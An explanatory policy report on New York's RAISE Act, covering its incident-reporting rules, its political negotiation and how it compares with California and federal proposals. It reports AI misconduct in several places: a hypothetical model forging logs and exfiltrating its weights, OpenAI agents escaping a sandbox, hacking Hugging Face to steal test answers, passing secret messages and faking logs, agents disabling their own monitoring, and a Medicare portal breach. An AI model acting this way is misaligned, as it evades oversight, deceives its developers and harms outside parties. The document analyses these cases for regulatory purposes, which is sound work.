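# New York's RAISE Act and who reports AI safety incidents

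## What the RAISE Act requires AI developers to report

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York law that requires companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence models to publish their plans for managing extreme risks and to report certain serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that lawmakers also pass a set of agreed changes. She signed those changes, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

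The June 2025 bill provided for incident reports from developers only. The final law also lets members of the public send reports to the state, but only developers must report incidents.

The chapter amendment replaced the earlier text with a new Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the new text and explains in its opening findings that prompt reports let the government keep watch in case frontier models develop capabilities that threaten the public.

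### Which developers the law covers

The law applies to frontier models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, like the models behind general-purpose chatbots. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

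Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer, so the duties can start before a model has any customers. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The definition does not limit this to revenue from AI or from New York, and a small laboratory inside a large corporate group would count as large.

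The Act covers only frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York, which includes a California company's model if the company offers it to customers in New York. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. So is Empire AI, a public-private consortium that gives New York researchers access to large computers.

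### Which events count

The reporting duty rests on two definitions, one inside the other. The inner one is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about by one of three routes. The model may give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. (Wiley's summary attaches a further condition to this last route, which the statute does not contain.)

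The definition excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The outer definition is the "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

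- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a person who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

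Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable on those grounds only if at least one person is injured; the threshold of 50 does not apply. If someone stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty under this Act to report the theft until it caused bodily harm. A materialised catastrophic risk can consist of property damage alone, if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Deception of the developer is the only category that covers warning signs, because it requires no injury or loss. It is also the hardest category to apply, because the statute does not define when a risk has "materially increased".

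### From discovery to report

Section 1422 of the Act sets out the reporting procedure (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). A hypothetical case shows the order of events.

Suppose that a company called Halden, with $2 billion in annual revenue, uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its own software. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs that record the model's actions. Halden has nothing to report yet. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, its security team works out that the model deleted some entries and forged others to hide that it had opened accounts on outside servers and begun copying its own weights to them. Nobody is hurt, and nobody was testing for this behaviour. Only the deception could make this a critical safety incident.

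Halden now has 72 hours to report. Under the statute, the clock starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Halden's team had such facts on Tuesday afternoon, so the report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday, even if the company's risk committee plans to meet the following week to decide how to classify the event. The text joins the two triggers with "or" and does not state that the earlier one governs. Still, the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect if a company could extend the deadline by delaying its determination. Both triggers depend on what the developer knows, so if nobody had looked at the logs until June, the clock would have started in June.

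The report can be short. The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, as Halden's was. The statute does not require the form to cover the cause or what the company has done to prevent a repeat. It lets the state office that runs the Act add requirements by regulation, including for information from after an incident.

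On Wednesday at 10 a.m., Halden's investigators discover that the model has used one of the outside servers to break into the control system of a water treatment plant. An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has a shorter deadline of 24 hours, and the developer must disclose it to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. Halden has until Thursday morning to make that disclosure. On Wiley's reading of the two deadlines, it must still report to the state office by Friday afternoon, so the people who can protect the plant may hear about the danger a day before the AI regulator does.

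A week later Halden finds that the deception began in mid-February. It may file an amended report but does not have to. This is a weakness in the procedure, because a company three days into an investigation will often have some of the facts wrong. Unless the state writes a rule on follow-up reports, the first report could remain the only one.

The state office must review Halden's report. It may pass the report to other government bodies, based on factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing danger, and it must consider whether to send it to the attorney general, who can sue. From 2028 the office must also give the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

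Developers can also satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the office has designated. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to New York's, even if it does not require reports to New York. A developer that uses this option must declare its intention to follow the designated rule and send New York a copy of each report the rule requires when it sends the report to the federal authorities. Failing to meet the federal standard then counts as a violation of the New York Act. If the federal rule later becomes too weak to qualify, the office must withdraw the designation.

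### Summaries of risk from internal use

The law has a separate reporting duty for models that, like Halden's, never reached the market. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer may propose another reasonable schedule, which takes effect if the office agrees.

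These quarterly summaries fill a gap in the Act's other requirements by giving the state some view of the period before a model is deployed. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must review it at least once a year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in it. But deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, so a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before that report was due.

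A developer must summarise "any assessment" it has made of the risk from internal use, so how much the summaries reveal depends on the company. One that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The Act addresses this indirectly by requiring the developer's published framework to describe how it assesses and manages that risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A large developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law.

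### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating the Act. The grounds are failing to report an incident, failing to publish or submit a required document, making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and departing from the framework. Depending on severity, the civil penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For Halden, a first missed deadline would cost at most 0.05 percent of a year's revenue.

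The RAISE Act does not allow private suits. A person injured by Halden's model could not sue under the Act over the missing report, but would keep any rights they have under other laws.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If Halden had revenue of $200 million, its report would still be due at the same time on Friday, but Article 44-B would provide no fine for failing to send it. How much this matters depends on how many companies can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations without $500 million in revenue. The obvious example is a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold little.

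The Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. After notice and a hearing, the state office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. Companies that file these statements share the cost of running the office.

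### How the state has prepared

That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, a unit of New York's Department of Financial Services. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. One full-time hire is a small start about three months before the law takes effect, but according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), department staff with technology and cybersecurity expertise were already working on the Act, and the state expected to hire more people. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, said a process for examining companies' safety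 frameworks and emerging risks was in development.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to the Department of Financial Services, cited in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that a spokesperson gave no specifics when asked what the state would do about companies that fail to register. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models independently. The centre brings together more than 80 scientists and will work with DIGIT at the state's request, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

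A week later, on 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring the lawsuits. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act under Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). James (2026), in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, placed the unit in the same division and said it would also cover data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. The unit was still hiring when James announced it, about six weeks before the first incident report could be due.

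## What the sponsors, the industry and the governor each wanted

The RAISE Act is a compromise. Its sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, wanted to turn AI companies' voluntary safety promises into legal duties and to give the state early warning of danger. The trade groups that opposed them wanted Hochul to veto the bill, and many wanted a single federal law instead of state laws. Hochul wanted New York to match California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025.

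### The case for the June 2025 bill

Bores began his argument with the commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that the companies were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety documents. A company with profit targets to meet or money to raise has an "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut", he said, and a legal minimum counters that incentive. Gounardes (2025) similarly argued in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that many large developers had promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to.

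The sponsors also wanted the state to hear of danger before it caused harm. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required reports of any known "critical harm". That meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled through a weapon of mass destruction or an autonomous crime. It also required reports of four kinds of event that need not have hurt anyone, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm:

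- A model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request.
- A model's weights escape, or someone steals, misuses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorised access to them.
- The controls on a model fail critically.
- Someone uses a model without authorisation.

Stolen weights show why the sponsors cared about this. A thief may be able to alter the weights to remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and the harm could come months after the theft. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press, a news outlet that investigated the lobbying in both states, that the sponsors had worded the provision to "close a loophole". California's law required a report of stolen weights only if the theft led to death or injury.

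California's law allowed a broader range of people to report incidents. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* found a public reporting mechanism only in the California law, and the text of the New York bill contains none.

Some supporters had wider hopes for the bill. A group of New York parents urged Hochul to sign it as passed in a letter dated 12 December 2025 (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of AI chatbots and social media. The bill would have done little about such cases directly, because its safeguards concerned harm on a far larger scale.

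### The case against it

The most detailed objections came from NetChoice, a technology trade association, five days after the bill passed. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" gave developers no way to know what the law required. He wrote that a general-purpose model has countless uses and no developer can foresee every misuse. This was a fair criticism of the bill's toughest clause, which barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill did not define "unreasonable", and a first violation could cost $10 million. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", a problem common to many laws.

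Hedger also argued that the bill blamed developers for other people's crimes, and compared this to holding a carmaker liable for a speeding driver. The same day, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, made a similar complaint about uses that developers cannot control and urged a veto (CCIA, 2025). The bill's text addresses much of this criticism. Harm by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill also gave victims no right to sue.

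A third objection was based on the First Amendment. Hedger cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court found that California compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. He argued that a duty to describe how a company reduces the risk of critical harm raised the same problem. The final law still makes large developers publish such descriptions, so anyone challenging it could use the same argument. Hedger raised no specific objection to the 72-hour incident reports.

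Other opponents questioned whether the bill would achieve anything. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and "a concrete benefit to public welfare", according to Transformer.

The argument that lasted longest was that state regulation of AI would create a patchwork, with companies facing many sets of rules for one product. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made a constitutional version of this argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Courts have long read Congress's power over interstate commerce as a limit on the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that proposals such as New York's risked crossing that limit because they imposed costs on other states that far outweighed the local benefits.

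Both sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better, but replied that none existed. "The optimal version is one that exists," Bores told Transformer. Two state laws were also a modest burden at that point for a developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train its models. It could have met both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, although it would have had to check each event against two definitions. The burden would grow if many more states wrote their own definitions.

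### Hochul's rewrite and the deal

In the second week of December 2025, Hochul sent the legislature her changes. She proposed replacing the bill's entire text with the language of SB 53, with minimal changes, according to Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. City & State, a New York political news outlet, saw the draft and described it the same way in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

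Julie Samuels, who heads Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology industry, made the best argument for copying California. She told City & State that companies were already preparing to follow SB 53, so if New York adopted a similar framework, "we've just created a national standard". Hochul gave much the same reason when she signed the bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes her statement that the law created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

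The sponsors saw SB 53 as a minimum standard, and people close to the talks feared that Hochul's version would make it the maximum. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources saw little difference between signing the rewrite and vetoing the bill. SB 53 already bound the large developers, so copying it in New York would mainly have let the state's attorney general punish violations too. Unnamed sources familiar with the talks told City & State that the governor had presented the draft as take-it-or-leave-it and that a veto looked likely.

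Instead the two sides reached a deal, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The agreed changes replaced the whole bill, although she called them "certain clarifications" in her signing memo, which is quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The table below compares the three versions. The first and last columns follow the bill texts. The middle column draws on accounts by Lapowsky, Route Fifty and Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. Its references to SB 53, the California law that the draft copied, rely on Gluck's summary.

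| | June 2025 bill | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours; also 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What starts the clock | Learning of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Discovering an incident (SB 53) | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
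| Who reports, and to whom | Large developers, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division; no public channel | Developers; SB 53 also accepts public reports; press accounts name no New York recipient | All frontier developers must report to DIGIT; members of the public may |
| Reportable event | Critical harm, or one of four kinds of event showing increased risk of it | SB 53's critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, closely following SB 53; three of the four kinds require harm |
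| Ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage threshold | Over $100 million in total computing costs for training frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | 10^26 operations for incident reports; over $500 million in yearly revenue for safety frameworks and fines |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
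| Oversight office | None | None in press accounts | DIGIT |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger, and gained an office with the power to write rules. They also changed the wording on safety frameworks, so that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" various risks, rather than how it "approaches" them, as under SB 53. Bores said in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* that the deal had "moved it beyond SB 53".

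The industry's gains were larger. The final law dropped the deployment ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. It made stolen weights reportable only after an injury, which undid the sponsors' attempt to close California's loophole. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on following California on this point, and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise. The law also dropped a clause on distillation, which is training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Lapowsky reported that the sponsors had included it to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

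Some press accounts overstated how much the rewrite weakened the bill. Lapowsky wrote that the new language would require reports only after harm had occurred, but SB 53 and the final law both require them when a model deceives its developer, even if no one is injured. The final law also goes further than the June 2025 bill in two ways. Frontier developers with little revenue must report incidents, though they face no fine for failing to, and the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties instead of 100. The rewrite that the sponsors resisted also added a channel for the public to report incidents, taken from California's wording, which their own bill lacked.

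The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

### Money and influence

The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the June 2025 bill. Of these, 73 were in favour, including letters from AI safety groups, start-ups, investors and independent experts. Transformer cited polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill.

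The opposition spent heavily on lobbying and advertising. Transformer found in state disclosure records that the American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. One contract included "grassroots mobilization" through social media, petitions and community outreach. Advertising records showed that the group spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, and that these ads appeared more than six million times. The group spent a similar amount on Facebook ads, some of which gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

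Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who was running for re-election in 2026. Bores co-hosted an event in October 2025 that raised nearly $250,000 for her campaign, according to the San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had held fundraisers for her.

Claims that this money changed Hochul's mind are based on inference. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), released its first attack ad on Bores the same week as her rewrite. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Dayen's sources suggested she had held the bill for months to extract as much as possible from both camps. In Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Gounardes blamed "Big Tech and VC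 bullies". Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

The timing fits the suspicion, but it also fits a governor who wanted a bill that companies could accept and that resembled an existing law. New York does not disclose the details of chapter-amendment negotiations, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for what. Lapowsky's sources said that the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had sought, which counts against the idea that Hochul just adopted that group's requests. Gounardes gave firmer evidence of pressure on his own side, telling the San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues had "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendment.

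Leading the Future later opposed Bores's run for Congress in Manhattan. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, so Brockman was helping to fund opposition to the sponsor of a law his company had welcomed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the super PAC's spending against Bores at $8 million. Super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support him.

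Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led him 39 percent to 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, and Lasher was the favourite, had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending was partly meant as a signal to other politicians. A legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it may attract millions of dollars in attack ads, and perhaps more in support.

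### The push for one federal standard

Opponents of state AI laws also tried to get the federal government to override them. After Congress declined to block state AI rules in 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration could use it as a basis for challenging one in court.

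The argument for a national standard has grown stronger since then, because the common standard that Samuels had hoped for lasted less than seven months. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which goes beyond the California model by requiring AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other US jurisdiction required such audits, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

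Seventeen days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would set one national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk, and would override the corresponding parts of the New York, California and Illinois laws. Trahan argued that "a single, clear national standard" would protect the public without slowing innovation (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

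The federal bill's incident-reporting rules are closer than New York's law to what Bores and Gounardes first wanted. The bill sets a 72-hour deadline and would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The two sponsors could therefore lose their statute but regain some of what they gave up in December 2025.

The main objection concerns what states would lose in return. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the FRONTIER Act's block has no end date. If the federal rules proved too weak, or Congress failed to update them, states could not step in. The group also objected that developers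 would still be the first to decide whether to release a dangerous model, although it welcomed a provision that lets the government halt deployment.

Mandatory disclosure also has support on the political right. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with how fast AI changes. His position fits the final New York law better than the June 2025 bill, which included a ban on deployment.

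The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte's office had not announced a committee vote on it by early November. Unless Congress acts or a court intervenes, New York's reporting duties will begin on 1 January 2027.

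## Which events must be reported, and how fast

Under the final New York law, developers don't have to report most dangerous events unless someone is injured or the damage is enormous. Some people want a lower threshold so that the state also learns about near misses, while others want developers to report only grave events that they can identify with confidence. Both sides have had a real case to debate since July 2026, about five months before the law takes effect, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

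### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer with little supervision. The test ran in an isolated environment that should have kept the agents off the internet, but they exploited a software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to the test, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

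About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the research group Redwood Research and found that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

OpenAI itself disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems after 9 July, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, so the public learned of the break-in within 12 days. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. It is unclear when the company understood what was happening, partly because METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well it had investigated.

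California's SB 53 was already in force. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports under that law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

### How New York's definitions would apply

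New York's law was not in force, but its text can be applied to the same facts. The law might not have covered the models, because it sets a computing threshold and requires a link to New York. The model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and LawAI points out that public data does not show whether its training passed 10^26 operations. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, so the law might have applied to the incident through that model instead.

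If the models did qualify, the four kinds of critical safety incident would apply as follows:

- **Access to weights that causes injury:** No. Nobody has reported that the agents took or altered a frontier model's weights, and the break-in caused no known injury.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk:** No. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the law's routes to catastrophe, but the known damage came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
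- **Loss of control that causes injury:** No. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but they hurt nobody.
- **Deception of the developer:** Arguable.

Faking activity logs is a deceptive technique that subverts a developer's monitoring. The agents did this during a test, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills, not deception. The remaining condition is that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on an outside company while some of them hid what they were doing, which is a good argument that this condition was met. But they were trying to get the answers to a test, and the damage was limited.

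SB 53 has almost the same fourth category, and California's officials concluded that the incident did not meet it. Snow gave that view before METR and Redwood published their report in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. New York's office, DIGIT, could also interpret the wording differently. Still, a developer would have had a respectable legal argument that the final New York law did not require a report.

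The June 2025 bill almost certainly would have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Its definition of a "safety incident" included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. It also included the critical failure of technical controls, which is what happened to the isolated test environment. Either event qualified if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill counted mass damage from crimes committed by an unsupervised model as critical harm, and hundreds of agents had just done something that would be a crime if humans did it. The New York State Senate text made no exception for testing. If at least one of the models had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in within 72 hours.

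California had also considered a broader law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in too.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). It is also unclear whether that incident meets the "materially increased" standard.

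### Near misses or only grave events

The first argument for a high threshold is that a company that can be fined for failing to report needs to know what it must report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made this point in slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), advise governments to define incident reporting "with precision" and warn against accidentally creating a reporting duty when companies share information with each other. A developer that finds a weakness might hesitate to warn its competitors if the warning could start a legal deadline.

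A high threshold also helps a regulator focus on serious incidents. Companies worried about fines may report anything that could qualify, and a small office could then miss an important report. The Forum's slides add that a reporting rule cannot replace the capacity to respond. DIGIT is new and has not yet shown that it can respond.

The case for a low threshold is that near misses can teach as much as disasters while doing much less harm. If an agent escapes a test environment and does little damage, the state can still learn which control failed and whether other developers rely on the same one. It would lose that chance if developers reported only after injuries. Bores made a similar point to Mission Local, comparing AI safety to national security, where governments plan their response before an attack comes. The New York law's findings support him, describing reporting as a way to keep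 authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but three of the law's four categories do little to inform them of emerging risks.

Clarity and a high threshold do not have to go together. LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommends that California require a report whenever any of these events occurs, whether or not it causes harm:

- Someone gains access to unreleased model weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation.
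- A model gets around its developer's controls.
- A model carries out a cyberattack on its own.
- A model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

A company can observe these events, but it would find it much harder to decide whether an incident has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI calls this a judgment that a developer "cannot make with confidence". On this view, the final New York law sets a high threshold for most events and an unclear one for the only category that covers warning signs. The need for clear rules is therefore an objection to the current wording as well as to a vague lower threshold.

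LawAI also proposes a catch-all category for near misses and other events that a developer believes are important to public safety. This would be harder to enforce because a prosecutor would have to show what the company believed. A lower reporting threshold also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, so the proposal would require them to maintain reasonable detection procedures. For Europe, LawAI suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. New York's law has no such protection, but it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

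### 72 hours or 15 days

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's period can also start earlier, once a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company that took ten days to confirm its suspicions could therefore miss New York's deadline before California's 15 days began. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

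Early reports are most useful while a danger continues. Agents may still be running on outside servers, or other companies may have the same software flaw. A state that receives a report within three days can warn those at risk and ask the developer to preserve evidence before it is routinely deleted.

A short deadline makes reports less complete and less accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, in slides published by NIST, warns against deadlines "that don't allow for thorough analysis". Three days may be too little time to find out how an agent escaped, particularly if it faked its logs. New York reduces this problem by requiring a short report that need not cover the cause. But the developer must still explain why the event qualifies, which in a deception case means judging within three days how the deception affects catastrophic risk.

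A short first deadline works best with a compulsory follow-up report, so that the state gets an early warning and later a proper explanation. Neither New York's nor California's law requires a follow-up. LawAI criticises California's SB 53 for making amended reports optional and for giving Cal OES no power to demand a technical investigation.

The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence on how much it matters whether the deadline is three days or 15. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in within 12 days, so it would have met California's 15-day deadline if the law had applied. Under a 72-hour deadline, the state could have learned of the break-in up to nine days sooner, but only if OpenAI had recognised it immediately.

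In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of more than two months is far longer than either state would allow, so the case supports a firm deadline more than it supports 72 hours specifically. Even a firm deadline might not have helped. If OpenAI discovered the breach late, the reporting period would also have started late, and if the breach hurt nobody and involved no deception, neither state's law would have required a report. Developers would report a covered breach to the state's own office, and New York's law does not require them to tell the victim.

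### Attempts to lower the threshold

OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but on its own it would not cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, or the theft of the developer's weights.

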